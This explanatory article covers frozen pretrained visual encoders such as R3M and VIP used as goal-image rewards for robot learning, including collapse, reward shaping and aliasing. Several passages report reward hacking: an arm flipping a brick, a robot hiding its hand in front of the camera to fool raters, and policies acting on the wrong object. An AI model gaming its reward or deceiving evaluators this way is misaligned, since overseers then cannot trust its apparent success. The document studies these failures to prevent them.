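# Frozen pretrained visual encoders as fixed goal spaces for robot rewards

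## Goal images, encoders and rewards measured as distance

A goal image shows the state in which a robot should leave its surroundings. A person supplies the image in place of a written definition of success, and software scores the robot by how closely its camera view comes to resemble the image. The score usually depends on an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The distance between two embeddings is used to measure how different two scenes are. Since about 2022, roboticists have increasingly used frozen encoders pretrained on large collections of images or video. A frozen encoder's weights do not change while the robot learns or plans, so training the robot cannot alter how distance is measured.

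For example, an arm with a two-finger gripper might have to lift a block off the table. The goal image is a photograph of the finished state, with the gripper holding the block about 20 centimetres above the table.

The arm's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into the next movement, and today it is usually a neural network. One way to train it is behaviour cloning, in which a person repeatedly steers the arm through the lift and training adjusts the policy until its movements match the person's. Nobody has to define success, but the method provides no way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so the robot cannot improve by practising alone.

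Reinforcement learning adds that signal. The arm tries an action, a reward function returns a number, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Formally, the goal is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function defines the task, so if it is wrong, the robot will become good at the wrong task.

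### Why people would rather not write the reward

A reward for lifting a block can be easy to write but hard to compute on a real robot. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), a cube-lifting task gives a reward of 10 when the cube is at least 0.20 metres up, with light penalties on joint speed and abrupt commands. This rule requires the cube's height, which a simulator already stores. On a real table, the height has to be measured, and scoring the attempt becomes what *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) calls "a challenging perceptual problem of its own".

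Laboratories long relied on hardware to measure rewards. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) lists thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for detecting whether a door has moved, and notes that every new task needs its own instruments. The alternative was to program a vision system or a set of rules of thumb for each task, which *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls "manual and tedious".

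Even with perfect measurements, a reward can produce the wrong behaviour. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with the exact position of both bricks available. The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. The paper therefore added partial rewards: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising it 3 centimetres, up to 0.5 for carrying it towards the second brick, and 1 for the stack. The arm then learned the whole task, but only after several versions of the reward had failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick over, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick and a flip was enough to earn it. In another, the arm never stacked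 the brick, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like these, where the measured reward is high but the outcome is not the one the designer wanted.

Writing rewards has become much less work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write a success-or-failure reward for a real robot from a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. Their reward for inserting a pin combines visual alignment, gripper height and an estimate of force. Their reward for threading a zip tie uses two camera views because a single view allowed false positives. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), the success detectors for the four real-world tasks run on the robot's own observations, so they need no external instruments. Someone or something still has to build a detector for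 each task, whereas a goal image would only require taking a photograph.

### Why comparing pixels fails

Summing the squared pixel differences between the current camera image and the photograph is the obvious way to measure distance to the goal, but it can rank a failed lift above a successful one. Suppose the arm covers 2,000 pixels and the block covers 50. If the arm reaches the photographed pose with an empty gripper while the block stays on the table, about 100 pixels are wrong: the 50 where the block should be and the 50 where it still lies. If the arm lifts the block but finishes a full arm's width to the left, as many as 4,100 pixels are wrong. By this measure, the failed lift is about forty times closer to the goal.

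Experiments on real robots showed this. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) reported that "the arm and shadows" dominate the pixel difference, and that in a common failure the arm matched its position in the goal image while smaller objects stayed where they were. In *Know Thyself*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that the pixel difference did not fall as the task progressed, even along a trajectory that led to the goal. They still compared pixels, but used the joint angles to work out which ones the robot covered and scored the robot and the rest of the scene separately. With this change, the measure fell as the task progressed.

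Removing the arm does not help with the order of steps, however. Some tasks require a detour. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) reports that when an object must go from A to B, the pixel cost usually sends the gripper straight to B without the object. A pixel match is also too strict. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) call such a reward "both uninformative and overconstrained", since a robot can succeed at most tasks without reproducing every pixel.

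### Distance between embeddings

An encoder, written φ, can avoid this problem. It maps the current image o to an embedding φ(o) and the goal image g to φ(g), where each embedding is a list of numbers. The distance is ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. An ideal encoder for the lifting task would encode the block's height and leave out the shadows. A small visual change that matters for the task would then produce a large change in the embedding.

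Real encoders are general-purpose and produce long embeddings. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a fixed image encoder, I-JEPA, which gives 1,280 numbers for each of 256 image patches. The basic version of its cost is the mean of all 327,680 squared differences. A block that fills two patches supplies less than 1 per cent of those terms, so an encoder does not automatically stop large objects from dominating the cost, and whether it does depends on what the numbers encode.

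Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, raised two objections to target images, whether compared as pixels or as embeddings. First, using a target image presupposes that the robot can reach a state that looks much the same, which rules out successes that look different. Second, a single image doesn't show which of its features matter. In their example, a door's colour changes with light and shadow, so the distance may depend more on the door's shade than on whether it is open.

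### A reward for learning, a cost for planning

In reinforcement learning, engineers turn the distance into a reward. The simplest form is r = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, which rises towards zero as the camera view nears the goal. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) instead reward each step with the distance before it minus the distance after it. If a movement brings the embedding from 5 units away to 4, the reward is +1, and if the arm then drifts back to 5, the reward is −1. The arm gets feedback at every step, whereas the 20-centimetre rule gives none until the block has been lifted. The same reward can also improve learning from demonstrations. Ma and colleagues give more weight to demonstrated movements with high reward, so that the moment of grasping, say, counts for more than the approach.

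The other use needs no policy at all. A planner searches for a good sequence of actions at the moment of acting, and the distance is the cost it minimises. For this it needs predictions of what each sequence would do. They can come from a simulator or from a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from past embeddings and actions. Most planners of this kind work by sampling:

1. Draw a few hundred random action sequences.
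2. Predict where each would leave the scene, and measure the distance from the predicted embedding to the goal embedding.
3. Draw the next batch near the sequences that scored best.
4. After some rounds, carry out the first action of the resulting plan, take a new picture and start again.

The two common versions differ in the third step. The cross-entropy method keeps a fixed number of the best sequences and centres the next batch on their average. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sequences, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. *WestWorld* (2026) uses MPPI for planning.

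*LeWorldModel* (2026) plans with the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 sequences per round and keeping 30, for 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates per plan. The basic set-up described in *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) ranks candidates only by their distance from the goal at the end of the predicted sequence. So if an empty gripper in the photographed pose gives a slightly smaller distance than a proper lift, a thorough search will tend to find and choose the empty gripper.

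With planning, a new task needs only a new photograph, but the robot needs a prediction model and must run a new search at every step. Reinforcement learning takes many trials beforehand, after which the policy acts without any search.

### Before large pretrained encoders

Measuring reward as distance to a goal image is an older idea than the encoders now used for it. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, defined the reward as e⁻ᴰ, where D is the distance between hand-designed summaries of the edges in the current image and in the goal image. The goal image for the video game Breakout was a black screen with no bricks left, and for Flappy Bird it was a small picture of the bird between two pipes. In both games the learner scored higher than one trained on a conventional reward. They also trained a simulated robot face to look happy or surprised, but did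 not train a robot arm. Because the agent keeps receiving reward even when it is doing the wrong thing, they had to cap the length of each attempt.

In the same year, Sermanet and colleagues trained a real robot arm using an encoder that was frozen in today's sense. They took a network trained to classify photographs, left its weights unchanged, and used 11 videos to fit small classifiers on its features that recognised the stages of a task. The reward came from these classifiers rather than from the distance to a single image. The arm started from a recorded movement that opened a door about one time in ten, and learned to open it consistently within 11 rounds of 10 attempts. This was about as fast as with a motion sensor on the door handle. Pouring was harder, and in one test video the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the liquid looked too much like the glass.

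Two systems from 2018 learned the distance itself. One was Universal Planning Networks, in which Srinivas and colleagues put a planner inside the network. The planner starts from a random action sequence and improves it by gradient descent to reduce the embedding distance to the goal. Training then compares the resulting actions with an expert's and adjusts the encoder to shrink the error, so the encoder learns distances that are useful for planning. Srinivas and colleagues then used the encoder to provide a reward for reinforcement learning. A simulated three-joint arm trained with this reward reached targets among obstacles about 70 per cent of the time, which was better than the expert. With rewards from the encoders of ordinary imitation learners, it succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. An encoder trained on arms with three and four links also supplied a useful reward for an arm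 with five. All the experiments were in simulation, and training used tens of thousands of demonstrations of closely related tasks.

The other system, RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), needed no demonstrations. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) collected camera images while the robot moved at random, then trained an encoder to compress them into short codes from which a second network could rebuild the images. The robot then practised on goals sampled from the space of codes, with the negative embedding distance as its reward. On a real arm, it learned to reach in about 10,000 samples, roughly an hour of movement, and to push a puck in about 25,000. Over 15 test runs, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a method that learned from raw pixels and pixel error.

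The comparison method differed in more than its reward, so that gap is not due to the distance alone. But in simulation Nair and colleagues changed only the reward, and embedding distance led to faster learning than pixel error. They could not track the puck's position during the real pushing runs, so their learning curve plotted the reward itself. Only their hand measurements of the final positions showed that the puck had moved when the distance fell.

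RIG's encoder kept training on new images as the robot reached new places, so the distance measure changed along with the policy. The encoder was also trained on one robot's own images, so a different scene would have required collecting new ones. Encoders such as R3M and VIP, which were pretrained on video of people doing everyday tasks, seemed likely to remove both limits because the network is already trained and the user supplies only the goal. More recently, *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) uses the last frames of successful demonstrations as goals and embeds them with the policy's existing visual encoder.

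If this approach works, a photograph and a downloaded network are enough to set a robot a new task. But distance measured by a frozen encoder might also reward wrong outcomes, such as an empty gripper held in the photographed pose, and it might work for one task, scene and robot but not for another.

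## What freezing the encoder prevents and what it leaves possible

A robot can lower the distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ between the encodings of the camera image o and the goal image g by changing o, which normally means moving something in front of the camera. If training can also change the encoder φ, training can lower the distance without anything moving. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but the robot could still lower the distance by changing the image in ways that don't complete the task.

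### Collapse in a trainable encoder

A hypothetical encoder for the block-lifting task outputs two numbers: the arm's position and 0.2 times the block's height. Position runs from 0 at the start to 1 in the pose shown in the goal image, and height runs from 0 on the table to 1 at 20 centimetres. The starting image then has the embedding (0, 0) and the goal image has (1, 0.2), so the distance between them is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02.

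This encoder can be made trainable by adding a single weight, w, which multiplies both outputs and starts at 1. The squared distance to the goal is then 1.04w², and its slope with respect to w is 2.08w. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore multiplies w by 0.792 at every update. The distance falls from 1.02 to about 0.10 after 10 updates and to about 0.01 after 20, although the arm has not moved. As w approaches 0, the embeddings of all images approach (0, 0), which researchers call collapse. The distance between any two images then approaches zero, and a reward of −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ approaches its maximum for every image.

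Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not differentiate the reward, so this exact failure can occur only if the encoder's training loss includes the distance. Collapse can also arise indirectly. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains an encoder for Atari games partly by using goals in the encoder's own embedding space, with a reward based on how similarity to the goal changes at each step. If all embeddings become the same vector, every reward is 0, and a network that predicts future reward can be exactly right by always predicting 0. The paper computes rewards with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which may add some stability, but acknowledges that the objective is still vulnerable to collapse.

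World models are more prone to collapse, where the encoder φ gives every image the same embedding, because prediction error often trains the encoder. The usual loss is ‖φ(o′) − f(φ(o), a)‖², where o is the current image, a is the action, o′ is the next image and f is the network that predicts its embedding. If φ gives every image the same embedding and f returns that embedding, the loss is zero. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) points out that such an encoder is optimal for prediction but useless for planning, since a planner has to tell states apart.

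Encoders do collapse in practice. *JEPA for RL* (2025) detects collapse by measuring how much embeddings vary across a batch of images, and reports that collapse drops this variance below 10⁻⁷. In *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an encoder for camera images collapsed when the reward predictor was trained separately from the encoder and the transition model. Jointly training a network to infer the action taken between two states prevented this, because that network needs embeddings that differ.

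Designers who train the encoder therefore add a safeguard. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) lists three common ones: predicting the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, penalising embeddings that vary too little or duplicate one another's information, and pushing the distribution of embeddings towards a bell curve.

### What freezing removes

Policy training changes only the weights given to the optimiser, and freezing the encoder leaves its weights out. In the invented example, w stays at 1, so the distance stays at 1.02 until the image changes. Ma and colleagues, who introduced the VIP encoder, treat the frozen encoder as part of the Markov decision process, the mathematical description of the problem the robot has to solve, so the policy cannot alter the encoder, just as it cannot alter the block's mass.

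A similar argument applies to world models. *From Observations to States* (2026) makes it formally for time-series forecasting, where a second network learns to match embeddings from a frozen encoder. Because those embeddings differ, no constant prediction can match them all. If half the images in the block example show the start and half show the goal, the best constant prediction is (0.5, 0.1), with a mean squared error of 0.26, whereas an accurate predictor can reach 0. The argument assumes that the pretrained encoder has not already collapsed, since freezing preserves whatever differences pretraining produced between embeddings but cannot add any.

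Freezing the encoder also does not make distances between embeddings useful. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proves conditions under which penalties on the embeddings rule out collapse, but notes that an encoder meeting them may still be insensitive to differences that matter for the task or sensitive to irrelevant ones. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* compared the three common safeguards against collapse using the same encoder architecture, predictor and data. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 per cent of trials on a task called Cup and in 41 to 76 per cent on one called Cliff. These encoders were trained rather than frozen, so the results show that avoiding collapse is not enough for reliable planning, but they do not measure how well a frozen encoder would do.

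### Which part stays fixed

A goal-image reward consists of an encoder, a goal image and a distance formula, and the reward function is fixed only if all three are. Systems differ in which of these parts they freeze. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes methods that apply a fixed distance formula to embeddings that the system learns. One of them is RIG, a 2018 system that practised on imagined goals and kept training its encoder.

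*Dream2Reward* (2026) freezes both the image and language encoders and trains only a network on top of them, which is used to compute the reward. Training can therefore change the score computed from an image's embedding, but not the embedding itself.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a world model that keeps its image encoder frozen throughout and trains a transition model to predict future embeddings. The distance between two real camera images therefore never changes, but the predicted distance for a plan can be wrong because it depends on the transition model. *LeWorldModel* trains its encoder together with its transition model, so the encoder is not frozen in the sense used here. A planner using the finished model still cannot shrink the distances, because it changes only the actions. AdaJEPA, cited in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*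 (2026), instead adapts a trained world model while it is in use.

The word "frozen" can also mislead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "frozen targets" for a safeguard against collapse in which the targets come from a running average of the encoder's weights, so they still change slowly.

A reward function can still be wrong when all of it is frozen. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained against frozen visual rewards could learn to act on the wrong object.

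### The VIP reward and what shaping preserves

Ma and colleagues reward each step with the fall in distance to the goal. They define S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, which is zero at the goal and negative elsewhere. When an action changes the image from o to o′, the reward is

R = S(o′; g) − S(o; g).

Adding and subtracting γS(o′; g), where γ is the discount factor, splits this into two parts:

R = (1 − γ)S(o′; g) + [γS(o′; g) − S(o; g)].

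The part outside the brackets is the plain distance reward, scaled by 1 − γ. The part in brackets is a potential-based shaping term, an extra reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, called the potential, which here is S. With γ = 0.9, a movement that brings the embedding from 5 units away from the goal to 4 earns −0.4 from the distance part and +1.4 from the shaping part, for a total of 1.

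Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a term of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. The intermediate values of S cancel when the terms are summed over time. The shaping term contributes γS(o₁; g) − S(o₀; g) at the first step and γ²S(o₂; g) − γS(o₁; g) at the second, so S(o₁; g) disappears. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the sum is −S(o₀; g), which depends only on the starting image. No action can affect it, so the shaping term can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

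Robots usually practise in attempts that end, where the cancellation is incomplete. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attempt of N steps leaves an additional term, γᴺ times the potential of the final state. The robot's actions influence where it finishes, so this term can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ corrects this by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends.

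Setting the final potential to zero can remove too much from the VIP reward. If γ = 1, the distance part is multiplied by zero and the whole reward comes from shaping. The total for an attempt is then S(o_N; g) − S(o₀; g), the starting distance minus the final distance. With the final potential set to zero, that total would not depend on what the robot did. In undiscounted attempts of fixed length, the final potential is therefore the entire objective, and the best policy is the one that finishes nearest to the goal embedding.

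Freezing the encoder also helps with reward shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that does not change over time. A frozen encoder and a fixed goal image provide such a potential. Grześ notes that learning can also work with changing potentials under fairly mild conditions. But if the encoder keeps training, the plain distance reward also changes, which changes the policy that shaping is supposed to preserve.

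Ma and colleagues are right that, in the discounted, infinite-horizon setting, their shaping term preserves the best policy for the distance reward. The guarantee covers only that reward, and whether that policy lifts the block depends on the encoder.

### When an empty gripper earns more than a lift

The invented encoder shows how the two can come apart. The goal embedding is still (1, 0.2), and each attempt starts at (0, 0). In one attempt the arm reaches the photographed pose with nothing in its gripper. In another it lifts the block to the full height but stops short of the photographed pose, at 0.7. With γ = 1, the rewards are:

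| Final state | Embedding | Distance to goal | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pose, block still on the table | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Block lifted, arm slightly off | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Block lifted, right pose | (1, 0.2) | 0 | 1.02 |

The failed attempt earns a higher reward than a lift that most people would accept. A perfect match to the photograph still earns the most, but any full lift that leaves the arm more than 0.2 from the photographed pose scores below the empty gripper. If grasping the block tends to disturb the arm that much, training will favour leaving the block alone.

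With discounting, even a perfect lift can score lower than an empty gripper. Suppose the empty gripper reaches its pose at step 10, while a careful grasp and lift takes until step 40. For simplicity, assume the distance changes only on arrival. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.82 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.74, for the empty gripper and 1.02 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.68, for the perfect lift.

The block's exact height can be recovered by dividing the encoder's second output by 0.2, but height counts for too little in the distance. If the encoder encoded height at full weight, the goal would be (1, 1). The imperfect lift would then finish 0.3 units away and the empty gripper 1 unit away, so the lift would correctly rank as closer to the goal. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) describes the same problem in trained networks, where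 an object's position and orientation can be easy to recover from an embedding and still barely affect distance. Its remedy, SCALE, trains the encoder so that distances between embeddings correlate with distances between the underlying states. Planning with SCALE succeeded more often than with LeWorldModel on both manipulation and navigation tasks, but SCALE can't be applied once the encoder is frozen.

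### Aliasing fixed at pretraining

If the invented encoder multiplied height by 0.01 instead of 0.2, an empty gripper in the right pose would finish only 0.01 from the goal. This is called aliasing, when two states that differ in a way that matters for the task have nearly equal embeddings. Freezing the encoder makes the aliasing permanent, so an empty gripper in that pose would still be 0.01 from the goal after ten thousand failed lifts.

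If the embedding contains almost no information about the block, the reward barely depends on the block. The policy may be unable to compensate, because in Ma and colleagues' set-up it receives the same embedding and so has little information about where the block is.

Fine-tuning an encoder often helps the policy that uses it. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compares pretrained encoders as inputs to policies for two-armed robots, and fine-tuning improved every encoder it was applied to. None of the benchmark's diagnostic measurements reliably identified the best encoder in advance. These results don't show how well distance works as a reward. An engineer can use two copies of the encoder, fine-tuning the one that feeds the policy and freezing the one that computes the reward. This improves the policy's input but doesn't remove any aliasing in the reward.

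### Unfamiliar images

An encoder may also give a poor embedding to an image unlike those it trained on. As RIG's policy improved, it could reach states that the encoder had never trained on, which led to what Nair and colleagues call "arbitrary encodings". They therefore kept training the encoder, which improved performance. The extra training did not encourage the collapse described above, because the encoder had to preserve enough information for a second network to rebuild each image.

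A frozen encoder cannot adapt in this way, so it depends on the breadth of its pretraining data. Optimisation makes rare errors more important. If the encoder wrongly places one in a thousand unfamiliar views near the goal embedding, a robot that tries 10,000 such views will find about ten of these errors, and reinforcement learning will make the actions that led to them more likely.

Some changes to an image should not affect the reward. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), which develops a reward model for robots, lists several: a hand, board, box or piece of cloth partly blocks the view, the background changes slightly, or a few irrelevant objects appear away from the work area. The model's target score stays the same in each case because the robot's real progress has not changed. Freezing an encoder does not make its embeddings insensitive to these changes, so a passing hand could move the embedding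 further than a successful grasp does.

### Acting on the view

The robot can also change what the camera shows without changing the part of the world that matters. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human judgements. A person repeatedly chose the better of two short clips, a model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

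In this case, the reward came from human judgments rather than a frozen encoder's measure of distance to a goal image. The people could also correct the reward during training, because they kept receiving new comparisons to judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the raters having only one viewpoint.

Ambiguous camera images remain a problem with frozen encoders. If a real grasp and a hand held in front of the object produce the same image, any encoder that receives only that image will give both the same embedding. The information is lost at the camera, so neither fine-tuning nor a better pretrained network can recover it. A second camera at a different angle can separate the two cases if the reward uses both views and the robot cannot block both at once.

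## R3M and VIP: encoders trained on human video

R3M and VIP are pretrained on human video and then frozen, so a reward built on either one depends on how pretraining arranged the embeddings. R3M's training gives frames that are close in time similar embeddings and aligns the embeddings with written descriptions of the action. VIP's training is meant to make the embedding distance between a frame and the end of a clip represent the time remaining.

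R3M and VIP are easy to compare because they share an architecture and training data. Both use ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for images, and both learned from the same preprocessed subset of Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video from over 70 locations. The subset contains about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each, or 4.3 million frames in all.

### How R3M trains its encoder

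In *R3M*, Suraj Nair (not the Nair who led RIG), Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) wanted an encoder that captures how scenes change, represents the objects people handle and leaves out irrelevant detail. Each training step uses five frames from each of 16 clips: one from the first fifth of the clip, one from the last fifth, and three more in time order.

The three ordered frames, i, j and k, supply the time-contrastive loss. If d(i,j) is the distance between the embeddings of frames i and j, and x is a frame from a different clip, the loss is

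−log [e^(−d(i,j)) / (e^(−d(i,j)) + e^(−d(i,k)) + e^(−d(i,x)))].

The fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0 when i is much closer to j than to the other two frames. For example, if j is 1 unit from i, k is 3 and x is 5, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. If all three are 2 units away, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. The implementation uses three frames from other clips instead of one. This loss depends only on comparisons between distances, so it does not specify how far a frame should be from the end of its clip.

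The language part of the training uses the description that comes with each clip, such as "putting the apple on the plate". A second network takes the embeddings of the clip's first frame and a later frame, along with an encoding of the description, and scores how well the change between the frames completes the described action. The loss has the same form as before, falling when the score is higher late in the clip than early in it, and higher for frames from the matching clip than for frames from another. Training adjusts the encoder along with the scoring network, which makes the embeddings more likely to represent the apple and the plate. An embedding-distance reward uses only the encoder, not the scoring network.

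Finally, the training adds two penalties on the embedding, one on the sum of the absolute values of its numbers (the L1 penalty) and one on its overall length (the L2 penalty). The L1 penalty pushes many of the numbers towards zero. Nair and colleagues expected this to help when a policy learns from few demonstrations, because the policy would have fewer irrelevant inputs that could cause errors when it drifts away from the demonstrated states. Both penalties have a weight of 0.00001, while the time and language losses have a weight of 1.

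### R3M as an input for imitation

Nair and colleagues tested the encoder by freezing it and training a small policy on its embeddings with behaviour cloning. The policy also received readings from the robot's joints or gripper. The 12 simulated tasks included opening a microwave, hammering a nail and turning a pen in a robotic hand, and none of the simulators appeared in the pretraining data. The researchers varied the camera view and the number of demonstrations, from 5 to 100.

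The policies succeeded about 62 per cent of the time on average, over 20 percentage points more than with an encoder trained from scratch. They also did over 10 points better than with the best existing encoders, including CLIP, which is trained to match images to captions. The averages use the best success rate reached during each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

Removing the language loss lowered average success the most, from 62.4 to 53.2 per cent, and lowered success on the two robotic-hand tasks from 65.0 to 45.6 per cent. Removing the L1 penalty lowered the average by only 3 points and slightly improved results on the hand tasks. The training method also mattered separately from the data. An encoder trained on the same Ego4D frames with MoCo, which compares still images, reached 42 per cent on the kitchen tasks, compared with 53 per cent for R3M.

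Nair and colleagues then took a real arm into a student's apartment and gave it 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks:

| Task | R3M | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 80% | 70% |
| Put a face mask in a drawer | 30% | 10% |
| Put lettuce in a pan | 60% | 0% |
| Push a mug to a target | 70% | 40% |
| Fold a towel | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 56% | 24% |

Each task had only 10 trials, so the difference on the drawer task is a single success. The gaps on the lettuce and towel tasks are much less likely to be due to chance.

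These experiments show that R3M is a good input for a policy, but none of them used it as a reward. Nair and colleagues left for future work whether the embeddings or the language score could provide one. The two uses place different demands on an encoder because a policy can learn to give a large weight to something that barely changes the embedding, such as a block's height, whereas a fixed distance formula cannot.

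### VIP: a video clip as an attempt to reach a goal

Ma and colleagues designed VIP to provide rewards. They treat a video clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame, which becomes the goal, g. Every earlier frame gets a reward of −1 and the goal gets 0, so the best behaviour is to reach the goal as soon as possible. The clip needs no labels or task definition, and any segment of it can serve as a shorter clip with its own start and goal.

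In reinforcement learning, the value function V(o; g) gives the total discounted reward that a good policy with goal g would collect starting from the state in frame o. Under this reward, V equals minus the discounted number of steps left. If V could be learned from video, it would measure progress towards any goal image.

Most methods for learning the best value function require the action that led from each state to the next. A video shows the hand moving but doesn't record the commands that moved it. VIP avoids the need for actions by rewriting the learning problem in its dual form, a standard optimisation technique that replaces the original unknowns with one variable for each constraint.

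The original problem is to find the human behaviour that collects the most reward, minus a penalty for straying from what the videos show. The unknowns are how often a person visits each state and takes each action there. The constraints ensure that a person is in a state only as often as they start there or arrive from another state. The dual problem assigns a number to each constraint, and the number for state o is its value, V(o; g). For any set of these values, a formula gives the best visiting frequencies, so there is no need to search for them. Ma and colleagues also assume that an action always has the same result in the same state, which lets them use the next video frame instead of a prediction based on the action. Together, these two steps remove actions from the problem.

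The dual problem is to find the V that minimises

(1 − γ) E[V(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(r + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))],

where o₀ is a clip's first frame, o and o′ are consecutive frames within it, r is the reward at o, γ is the discount factor and E stands for an average over the sampled video. The expression inside the exponential compares a frame's value with its reward plus the discounted value of the next frame. It is zero when the two agree. The encoder comes in because V sees frames only through their embeddings, and training looks for the encoder that makes this minimum as large as possible.

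### From the dual problem to a training loss

Solving for V and the encoder together would be difficult, so Ma and colleagues assume that the best value function has the form S(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the negative distance between embeddings. This leaves only the encoder φ to train.

Maximising the expression above is the same as minimising its negative, which contains −log E[exp(r + γS(o′; g) − S(o; g))]. For numerical stability, Ma and colleagues replace this term with log E[exp(S(o; g) − r − γS(o′; g))], which is never smaller. Since r is −1 before the goal, the loss becomes

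L(φ) = (1 − γ) E[−S(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(S(o; g) + 1 − γS(o′; g))],

averaged over goals. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, a follow-up that also accepts goals in words, print the loss in this form.

Writing d₀, d and d′ for the distances from o₀, o and o′ to the goal makes its effect easier to see:

L(φ) = (1 − γ) E[d₀] + log E[exp(1 + γd′ − d)].

The first part of VIP's loss pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last, which serves as the goal. The second part rises when a frame is too close to the goal compared with the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames away from the goal. R3M's time loss draws neighbouring frames together, whereas VIP draws the first and last frames together and uses the second part of its loss to arrange the frames between them. In practice, the second part also includes three pairs of frames from other videos.

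The VIP paper prints this loss with the signs of d and d′ reversed, as does the conference version by Ma and colleagues. The printed exponent is d + 1 − γd′, but the derivation gives 1 + γd′ − d. For example, with γ = 0.98, if a clip approaches its goal from distance 1.98 to 1 over two consecutive frames, the derived exponent is 0 and the printed one is 2. If the clip moves away, from 1 to 1.98, the derived exponent is 1.94 and the printed one is 0.06. Training lowers the exponent, so the printed signs would favour embeddings that move away from the goal. The code listing in the VIP paper has the correct signs, so the reversal is probably a misprint rather than a fault in the released encoder.

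### Distance as discounted time

A correct value function obeys the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state on the best path equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a reward of −1 and with distance equal to minus the value, this becomes

d = 1 + γd′.

The goal is at distance 0 from itself. VIP uses γ = 0.98, so a frame one step earlier should be at distance 1, the frame before that at 1 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98, and the next at 1 + 0.98 × 1.98 = 2.94. In general, a frame n steps from the goal has a distance of (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/0.02. The reward for a step is the resulting fall in distance:

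| Steps to the goal | Distance | Reward for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 0.37 |
| 150 | 47.6 | 0.05 |

The distance cannot exceed 50, so steps far from the goal change it very little. At 150 steps from the goal, the length of the longest clips, a correct step earns a twentieth of the reward for the final step. A small visual disturbance could therefore hide early progress more easily than late progress.

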